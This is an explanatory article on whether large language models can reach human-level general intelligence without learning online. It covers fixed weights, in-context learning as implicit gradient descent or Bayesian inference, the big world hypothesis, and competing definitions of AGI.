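# Can large language models reach human-level general intelligence without learning online?

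## What does it mean to say that language models cannot learn online?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers spend months training a model to set its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After release, the weights don't change, even if millions of people use the model, correct it and explain their work to it.

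Human employees get better at a job by doing it. Language models seem to lack this ability, known as online learning, which means learning from experience as it arrives, during use rather than in a separate training phase. Many researchers think the lack is serious. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that researchers often name continual learning as what is missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across the range of cognitive work. Continual learning is a broader term than online learning and means lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without the loss of earlier abilities. The strongest version of the worry is that language models cannot reach human-level general intelligence until somebody invents a different architecture.

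Suppose a company whose financial year begins in April uses an AI assistant to write its sales summaries. The company uses "first quarter" to mean April to June, but on Monday morning the assistant takes it to mean January to March. An employee corrects it, and the rest of Monday's summaries are right. On Tuesday she opens a new session, and the assistant makes the same mistake again. Programmers know this problem well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections.

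### Why Monday's correction is gone on Tuesday

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers according to its own weights and passes the results to the next. The model computes these intermediate results, called activations, anew for each text, but the weights stay the same. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and starts another pass.

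Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a third list, a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens before it, and combines their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This is how the model can connect "quarter" in Monday afternoon's request with "April" in the morning's correction. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them for later tokens.

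A token can draw on earlier text only within the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. As of June 2026 the largest Claude windows held a million tokens, or about 12 novels. A conversation gradually fills the window, because each request contains the whole history so far plus the new message. Anthropic calls these conversations "stateless" because the model keeps nothing between requests, so the calling software has to send the history every time. Providers can save the cache for a while to avoid recomputing a long prompt, but Anthropic points out that the saved tokens still take up room in the window. Caching also does not give the model access to text that is left out of the request.

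A little notation makes Tuesday's failure exact. Write θ for the weights, and p(answer | text; θ) for the probability of an answer given the text in the context window. Then:

- Monday afternoon: p(answer | correction, request; θ)
- Tuesday morning: p(answer | request; θ)

The weights θ are the same in both lines. On Monday the correction is in the text and changes the answer. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from material in the context while the weights stay fixed. On Tuesday the correction is missing, so the probabilities are the same as if Monday had never happened. To get a different result from the same model, somebody has to change θ or put some trace of the correction back into what the model starts from. Much of the debate is about which of these could be enough for human-level general intelligence.

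### How the weights get their values

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. Pretraining uses the most computation. Developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples, and for text, its task is mostly to predict the next token. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token, calculates what small change to each weight would have made that token more probable, and applies those changes. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

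Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

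Before release, the developer combines the model with other software. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. In ordinary use, the system runs only forward passes, without the training step that compared the output with a target and corrected the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication Transformer, explains that telling the model it did a good job doesn't change the weights either. When an assistant seems to remember a user, it is usually because the software has saved notes and supplies them to the model again.

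Developers update models by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers usually make these changes centrally, on a cycle of weeks to months, and not after each conversation. If the provider collects Monday's session, the correction could conceivably affect some later version, but it won't help on Tuesday. A strong effect would also be unwelcome, because the same weights usually serve many other customers, and most of them start their first quarter in January. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes models as trained in stages and released to users as "mostly static artifacts".

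### Three things "cannot learn online" may mean

The narrowest meaning is that a deployed model's weights do not change in response to what it encounters in use. Software engineer Sean Goedecke uses this meaning in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, where he writes that a released model can take new information into short-term memory but not into long-term memory. By this standard, the sales assistant would still be unable to learn online even if it had a flawless file of notes on the company's habits.

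The claim that language models cannot learn online can mean that they make no lasting improvement by any means, so that Monday's experience never makes Tuesday's work better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and allows that a model which writes notes for itself may carry something over to the next conversation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sets out a formal test that also leaves the mechanism open. A learner passes through a series of stages, and between stages it may change its weights, edit its prompt, write to an external memory, attach an extra component or do nothing. The experimenters then measure how well it does on earlier and later tasks. An assistant that saved "first quarter = April to June" on Monday and loaded the line on Tuesday would have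 learned something in this sense, though perhaps not much.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as learning during use only if something goes back into the system and influences its later behaviour. A model that generates twenty answers and keeps the best has improved one reply, but the system is usually the same afterwards.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, was bothered that language models' improvements don't last (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his production work. When he drafted an essay with a model paragraph by paragraph, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he had rewritten a few. The model lost everything it had picked up about his taste when the session ended.

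These two meanings differ because weight updates and lasting improvement can each occur without the other. The notes file gives some lasting improvement with no weight update. In-place test-time training (In-place TTT), one of the methods that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares, changes some of a model's weights while the model processes an input and then resets them before the next, so no improvement carries over to later inputs.

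**No ability to form new concepts after training.** The assistant made its mistake about quarters because it lacked information. Any current model already has the concept of a financial year and only needed to be told when this one begins. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes information, which is keeping track of what is going on, from the more demanding category of knowledge, which includes wholly new ways of thinking about the world. Its main examples of learners who build knowledge are AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached expert strength by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career. Both build on what they have already learned and can work out things that nobody has shown them. On this view, no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a fifteen-year-old becomes a world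 expert.

In the comments under that essay, people talk past one another about what counts as continual learning. One reader describes an agent that records his favourite colour in a database and can always look it up later. The essay's author answers that this is definitely not the "real" kind, and that he has no opinion on whether to use the name for it. His objection is not that the entry might get lost. Another reader points to a method that generates small additions to a model's weights directly from a document. The author does not count that either, so a change to the weights is not sufficient for him, even though he thinks that learning on the scale of his examples requires one.

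### Three things "architectural breakthrough" may mean

The other half of the claim is ambiguous too. In terms of p(answer | text; θ), someone who wants better answers on Tuesday could change the function p, the way θ gets its values, or the text that reaches the model. People have used "breakthrough" for all three kinds of change.

A *new network design* changes the function. In Google's Titans, for example, a small memory module runs beside a larger core, and the module's weights change during use while the core's stay frozen. In the strict sense, architecture means only the layout of the network's computation.

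A *new training procedure* can change when and how the weights get updated without changing that layout. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress, describes how the transition happens in that scenario. Developers fine-tune the models again every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from work the models have done on the job. He calls the early version "janky". The network trained this way could still be an ordinary transformer.

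*New software around an unchanged model* leaves the model's design and weights as they are. Hou and colleagues call this software a harness and divide it into memory (stored information that later sessions can read), skills (tools and pieces of code that the model can call) and protocols (system prompts, rule files and message formats). For instance, an agent called Voyager writes programs as it explores its environment and keeps the useful ones in a library, so it gains abilities without any change to its weights.

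Some methods fall between these groups. A low-rank adapter adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but most engineers would regard it as a way of training an existing design. The boundary matters mainly for judging predictions. If daily fine-tuning of an ordinary transformer worked, the prediction that language models needed a new architecture would be wrong, though someone who had said they needed "a breakthrough" could still claim to have been right.

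### The argument

With the terms in place, the case against language models runs as follows:

1. Deployed language models run with fixed weights.
2. Human-level general intelligence requires lasting learning from experience.
3. Material in the context window, and notes that the software keeps between sessions, cannot supply that learning.
4. Developers cannot update present transformers in use well enough to supply it either.

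Therefore language models will not reach human-level general intelligence without a major architectural change.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the writers it draws on often make more cautious claims themselves. Patel sees "no obvious way" to fit online learning into current models, but he expects they will eventually learn on the job. The LessWrong essay includes an explicit warning not to read it as an argument that language models cannot scale to superintelligence.

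The premises also depend on one another. Premise 1 concerns only weights, so it could be true of an assistant that improves every day by other means. Premise 3 rules that out. Premise 4 then has to rule out the most direct remedy, changing the weights. Whether it does depends largely on the phrase "well enough", which requires an update to teach the new thing with a reasonable amount of resources and without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material.

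Someone may defend premise 2 with the LessWrong essay's demanding examples, such as the invention of a new science, and then support premise 3 with cases in which an assistant merely forgot a preference. Each premise may sound right on its own, but the argument needs both to use the same requirement. The premises also do not fully support the conclusion. If developers cannot at present update transformers well enough, the fault could lie in the network design or in the training procedure, and only a fault in the design would call for a new architecture in the strict sense. Premise 2 also assumes, without saying so, that the learning has to happen in use. Developers already produce lasting improvement by releasing a better model every few months, and a defender of the argument must explain why that is no substitute.

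There are two common replies. The first is that premise 3 is false because models already adapt within their context, so longer windows and better notes may be all that lasting learning requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has considered this possibility. The second is that more training will make the gap unimportant. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it".

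## Does human-level general intelligence require learning on the job?

According to premise 2, human-level general intelligence requires lasting learning from experience. Every human expert became one that way. But a machine might become as capable in another way, for instance by knowing so much at the start that it has little left to learn. Defenders of the premise have to explain why that would fail.

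### Patel's editors

Patel gave his explanation in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and help him draft essays. These tasks are short and self-contained, and their input and output are both text, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten. The larger problem was that the models did not improve from there. He could keep rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each session, but this produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people.

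Patel's human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing exercises for them. They noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and what excited him, and changed how they worked. He thinks workers are useful mainly because they build up context, look hard at their own failures and find small efficiencies with practice, rather than because of their raw intelligence.

Patel compares two ways of teaching the saxophone to explain why instructions can't replace learning on the job. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his imaginary alternative, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practicing. When that fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next student. Patel thinks no notes could ever be good enough,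 yet users have no other way to teach a language model, because each new session, like a new student, starts without the experience of the last.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel guesses that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models would do many subtasks fairly well but couldn't build up the context that an employee has. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person for the job. His estimate relies heavily on his own experience with the models of mid-2025.

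The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he suspects much of the trouble is a "skill issue", meaning that the user hasn't found the right technique yet. Patel had put a lot of work into his tools, but far less than someone could, and far less than it takes to train a person. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and the residency loses so much money that it needs a subsidy. Many ordinary employees also take years to earn back their cost. Mowshowitz thinks the results would be very different if a company spent that much on a model for one job, with its own training data and tools and a rule for passing unusual cases to a supervisor.

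Mowshowitz doesn't accept the saxophone comparison either, because the next student could read millions of tokens of notes, and the teacher could send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as she liked. He is confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He may well be right, and playing well would then not require a player that learns. But somebody still has to learn, and in his example it is the engineer, who listens to the robot, finds the mistake and changes the program. Patel's editors improved without an engineer, which is a large part of why Patel finds them useful.

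### Teaching every skill in advance

Patel extended the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then a supply chain of companies was building practice environments for reinforcement learning, where models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance is pointless because they can pick up Excel when they need it, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

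The fuller written text, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge comparing today's model training to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their thinking into code. Now companies pay doctors and people with PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate those examples. Millidge takes the need for so much expert labour as a sign that the models still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI must have.

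Patel's best example comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for this task. Patel agrees, but he objects that the training would cover one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and that the biologist has a hundred other small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each one wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a human assistant needs only an explanation and some practice.

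Patel considers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, may be more efficient than having every copy of the model relearn it for every customer. He grants this for browsers and other common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The second is that developers might need to train only one kind of worker in advance, an AI researcher, whose copies could then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel finds this very implausible because human researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated ones would have to solve it without a child's basic learning abilities. He adds that a company with this plan would have no reason to teach its models office skills such as making PowerPoint slides.

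The point about PowerPoint is weak, because a company can expect to automate research in a few years and still want to sell something to consultants this year. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case that describes most human workers. A new doctor arrives with years of general training and then learns how a particular hospital does things. A model could likewise be trained to use Excel in advance and then slowly pick up a company's habits on the job, and the advance training would not have been wasted. The spending that Patel describes is still good evidence for the narrower claim that models in late 2025 could not cheaply learn such skills on the job.

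Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sees a slightly different weakness. He thinks models are worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. If he is right, updating a model's weights every night would not be enough for it to match one of Patel's editors. An editor who hears that a joke fell flat will choose differently in the next ten episodes, but a model that generalises badly might only avoid that joke. Better generalisation would also make learning on the job less important, since a model could apply more of its existing training in an office it had never seen.

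### A world too big to learn beforehand

Patel's case depends on what jobs are like. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to think learning can never stop. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can therefore have a perfect picture of the world, so it has to use rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part.

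The reasoning fits in two lines. Suppose that an agent with weights θ passes through situations 1 to T, and that e_t(θ) is its error in situation t. Compare the lowest average error that two agents of the same size could achieve, one with a single permanent setting of its weights and one that finds the best setting for each situation:

- Fixed weights: min over θ of (1/T) Σ e_t(θ)
- Changing weights: (1/T) Σ [min over θ of e_t(θ)]

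An agent that keeps one setting can never do better than an agent that uses the best setting for each situation, and it does equally well only if its setting is the best in every situation. In a big enough world, no agent has the capacity for such a setting. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the alternative as "tracking", in which an agent keeps updating an approximate solution. Researchers had often modelled this by artificially limiting the agent. The paper instead treats the agent as part of its own environment, so the world is bigger than the agent from the outset.

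Sutton and Javed use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, the artificial training examples that developers add to text from the internet. Sutton says that a program that generates such data describes a small world, which will differ from the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Someone who already understood the problem would have to design the right data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need such an expert. Their interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed asked in response how many engineers had corrected the simulator each time it failed to match the road. The same question applies to Mowshowitz's saxophone robot.

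Text in the context window can adapt a language model's answers to a new situation while θ stays the same, which gives language models a way around the two lines above. Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but he insists that the weights must be able to change too. He points to people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on it. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, as the brain replaces knowledge that had held true for twenty years. Premise 3 is about whether material in a context window could ever do as much.

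The hypothesis is not enough to establish premise 2. People's brains are also far smaller than the world, so a machine does not need perfect solutions to match them. The comparison above was between agents of equal size. A very large fixed model, trained on far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, might make fewer mistakes overall than a person who never stops learning but has seen much less. Javed had earlier claimed only that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent "for many problems", in the abstract of a 2023 talk published by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is most convincing for knowledge that no training set could contain, such as how the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest, since they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

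### What counts as AGI

Some definitions of AGI make premise 2 true automatically. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities, which include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and speed, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and only a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

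One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. An examiner tells the system something, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then tests it in a new session with external tools switched off. The system may have to summarise a 3,000-word story, recall a phone number, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier, or keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder. The sales assistant from the previous section would fail this test on Tuesday morning. A file of notes would probably not help it pass, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard both database retrieval and very long contexts as workarounds that hide the missing memory.

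| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 more than doubled its predecessor's total score but made no progress on memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Full marks on everything else would add up to only 90 per cent, so no system can be AGI by this definition unless it forms lasting memories.

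Critics have questioned the arithmetic, mostly because it gives memory too little weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all, however well it scores for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the published scores with geometric means, which stay low if any component is close to zero. GPT-5, for example, scores 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on the four working memory subtests, which gives an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9. A zero for storage would sharply lower the overall score in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw the problem. They write that a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they advise readers to look at the whole profile of scores.

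The tests require much less learning than Patel does. Most of the storage points are for recalling names, faces, stories, lists and diagrams. Only two narrow abilities, following a user's preferences and retaining a procedure, come close to learning a job, and each is worth one point out of a hundred. Another point, under reasoning, is for a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes, and GPT-5 did not earn it. A system with an excellent memory could therefore earn most of the storage points without ever getting better at editing transcripts. On this definition premise 2 is true, but the learning it requires is modest, far less than the LessWrong essay's twenty-year career would require.

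Economic definitions of AGI lead to other answers. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting as AGI any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A product with fixed weights could clearly meet this standard too. Patel's own definition is more demanding: AGI would completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Under this definition, premise 2 is a factual claim about jobs, and it is plausible if most of them involve as much local knowledge as he believes. He also admits that his standard has moved. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects to say in 2030 that continual learning has improved a lot but that something else is still missing.

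If human-level general intelligence is defined by task performance, whether it requires learning on the job depends on what counts as one task. A model may rewrite a single transcript better than most people. But rewriting a transcript every week for a year, for a host whose preferences become clearer each time, could also count as one task, and a model's lack of lasting learning would show there. A test of short, separate problems doesn't measure this kind of learning, because the examiner supplies all the necessary information at the start.

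At the other extreme, Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, compares definitions and defines intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. By this definition, a system that could not adapt would not be intelligent at all, but the definition does not specify whether the adaptation must last beyond a session or change the model's weights.

### Intelligence or usefulness

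An engineer who lost the ability to form new long-term memories at forty could still design a bridge in an afternoon and explain every choice. Most people would still call her intelligent, but few employers could keep her in her old job. Much of Patel's case is about whether a model could do a job, rather than whether it is intelligent. In the essay where he complains about his podcast tools, he writes that a model which builds a working application from a vague description is best explained as a "baby general intelligence", but he denies that it can do an employee's work.

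The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thinks intelligence and learning on the job are harder to separate. People often regard how quickly someone learns a job as one aspect of intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence with short feedback loops, the kind an IQ test measures, from intelligence with long feedback loops, the kind that shows over months in a job. In humans the two kinds go together, so employers can use one as a sign of the other, but AI systems are relatively worse at the long kind. Premise 2 may seem obvious to some people and plainly false to others because they have different kinds of intelligence in mind.

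Greenblatt also doubts that the inability to learn on the job was what held models back in most useful work. As of June 2025, he thought AI agents could not match human software engineers given three hours for a task, usually because the agents were confused or bad at acting independently. Three hours is too short for months of accumulated context to matter much. He allowed that podcast editing might be different. Mowshowitz similarly argues that even models stuck near the 2025 level could transform the economy, because businesses would build new ways of working around what the models can do instead of waiting for models that fit existing jobs.

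AI research is the most consequential case. Greenblatt expects AI systems to automate it fully before they match the best humans in sample efficiency, or how much they learn from each example or trial. They could compensate with huge amounts of computation, purpose-built practice environments, and the ability to share each lesson with every copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and described the daily fine-tuning scenario, thinks that once models program better than any human, research will speed up so much that flexible online learning will soon follow. If they are right, premise 2 could be true but delay human-level general intelligence only briefly, because systems that can't learn on the job would help invent that ability. Patel compares this plan to losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. None of the three offers a direct test of whether AI systems can automate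 research to that extent without learning on the job.

Premise 2 is too strong if it requires a machine to learn as efficiently as a person does. A much less efficient learner might still match people at their work, given enough computation and enough copies. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much per operation as the best humans could therefore take in thousands of lifetimes of experience and would be far beyond human level. Patel expects a similar result once models learn online, because all the copies could pool what they learned in different jobs.

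## How does a model with fixed weights learn from its context?

The sales assistant got the rest of Monday's summaries right after one correction, although none of its weights had changed. According to Premise 3, this kind of learning could not replace lasting learning from experience. The first common reply is that in-context learning already replaces much of it. How much it could replace depends partly on what the model does with the correction. Researchers have described the process as a training step inside the forward pass, as a temporary change to the weights, and as a choice among hypotheses the model acquired in training.

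### A training step inside the forward pass

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the result of one such step while its own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt has two examples and a question. Input 1 goes with target 2, input 2 goes with target 4, and the model has to say what goes with 3. A conventional learner might fit the rule "prediction = w × input", starting from w = 0. As its measure of error it can use half the mean squared error over the N examples:

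L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A gradient step of size η subtracts η times the slope of L from w. Starting from zero, this gives:

w₁ = −(η/N) Σ (0·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

With a step size of 0.4, w₁ = (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The prediction for 3 is therefore 6.

To see the connection with attention, multiply the formula for w₁ by the new input, x_q:

w₁·x_q = Σ (η/N)·yᵢ × (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention layer adds up the values of earlier tokens in proportion to how well their keys match the current query. Let each example be one token, with xᵢ as its key and (η/N)·yᵢ as its value, and let x_q be the query. The layer computes exactly the sum on the right. In the example, the matches are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, the values are 0.4 and 0.8, and the output is 0.4×3 + 0.8×6 = 6. The layer never computes w. Its weights only turn tokens into keys, queries and values, and they do this the same way for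 any prompt. If the targets had been 3 and 6, the same layer would have output 9.

Von Oswald and colleagues' own construction can start from any initial rule, not just w = 0. Unlike a standard transformer, it uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax. Standard attention uses this function to convert the matches into positive shares that add up to one.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a layer that can do gradient descent actually learns to do it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on randomly generated regression problems, most with ten examples each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for linear regression data, one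 layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

The trained layer also had the weaknesses of gradient descent. It could learn a new rule from every prompt, but it could not adjust how it learned, because its step size was part of its fixed weights. A step size of 0.4 is ideal for the inputs 1 and 2. If the examples were 2 with 4 and 4 with 8, the same layer would arrive at w = 8 and answer 24, although the rule is still to double the input. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled the inputs beyond the range used in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

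Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they also transformed the inputs between steps. Since each layer performs roughly one step, the number of layers may limit how much a transformer can learn in a single pass.

The evidence for actual language models is weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues found a worse match when they used softmax attention, and they say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression. In a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this turns the construction into gradient descent on one example at a time, with steps that never shrink, so it may not settle on the best answer.

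*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The agreement between the two varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Changing the order of the examples also affected the two processes differently. Order makes no difference in the formula above, because the formula is a sum.

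Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers together with their scores. They prove that attention can combine these answers in much the same way as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Several language models did shift their output towards the high-scoring answers, and their attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. But the mathematical match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a model that had merely learned from text that high scores mark good answers might behave the same way. A transformer can clearly carry out gradient descent in its forward pass, though whether this explains most of what large language models learn from a prompt is still an open question.

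### The same answer from different weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed a more general result that does not depend on regression or linear attention. In a transformer, each attention layer feeds into an ordinary network layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The context has the same effect on this multiplication as a small change to W would.

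Let a be the vector that attention would pass on if the model saw only the question. With the context in place, attention passes on a + d instead. The next layer then computes:

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Now remove the context and look for a change M to the matrix that gives the same result from a alone. It has to satisfy (W + M)a = Wa + Wd, which means Ma = Wd. One solution is:

M = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Since aᵀa equals the same sum, Ma = (Wd)(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = Wd, as required. Many other matrices would also work, but M changes W the least, measured by the sum of M's squared entries. M also has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

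For example, let W = (2, 1), a = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0). The layer outputs 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 with the context and 3 without it. The formula gives M = (1, 1), so the changed matrix is (3, 2), which outputs 3 + 2 = 5 when applied to a alone. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version of the identity in a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

This refutes the argument that a model with fixed weights cannot learn anything while in use. For any one question, a suitable context can have the same effect as a change to W, but the equivalent change depends on the question. Suppose a second question produces a = (1, 0) and the context shifts it by the same d. The layer should output 4, but the matrix (3, 2) gives 3. The right change for this question is (2, 0), not (1, 1). In general, then, no single edited matrix can exactly reproduce the effect of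 a piece of context across questions.

The change M is also only a way of describing the calculation, because the hardware multiplies a + d by the original W and never computes M. When the employee opens a new session on Tuesday, the correction is missing from the context, so d and M are both zero.

The identity also does not prove that any learning took place. It holds for meaningless prompts, for untrained networks with random weights, and for networks in which a different kind of layer replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, one for each token of context, but they point out that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen error function.

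Their better evidence for learning comes from an experiment in which they gave a transformer regression examples in its context, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, and compared the weight changes implied by the context with those made by fine-tuning. The two sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. However, the models had been trained on linear regression, as in von Oswald and colleagues' work. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

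Dherin and colleagues also tried to make the change permanent. They computed the exact change for up to 100 sample questions, then fitted one fixed matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to all of them. As the number of sample questions grew, the patched model came closer to matching the original model with its context, even on questions outside the sample. The model was a single-layer transformer doing regression. If the method worked for a large language model, it could preserve Monday's correction until Tuesday, but someone would have to change the model's weights.

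### Choosing among learned hypotheses

The other main account is about what the model infers, whatever calculation it uses. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict the next word, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt with several examples of a task, the model can use the same ability to work out what they have in common.

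In the terms of probability theory, the model averages over the tasks it might be facing:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

The last factor, called the prior, is the task's probability before the model processes the prompt, and it comes from training. For instance, a model might have learned two rules, "add one" with a prior of 0.9 and "double" with a prior of 0.1. The example 1 → 2 fits both rules, so the probabilities stay the same. The example 2 → 4 fits only "double," so that rule's probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The model now predicts 6 for the input 3.

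Two examples were enough because the model had already learned the rule during training. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) makes this point about its theoretical setting, where the examples identify a task that the model has already learned. The textbook-like *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process "amortized" inference, because the model learns the inference rule once, during training, and then reuses it for each prompt.

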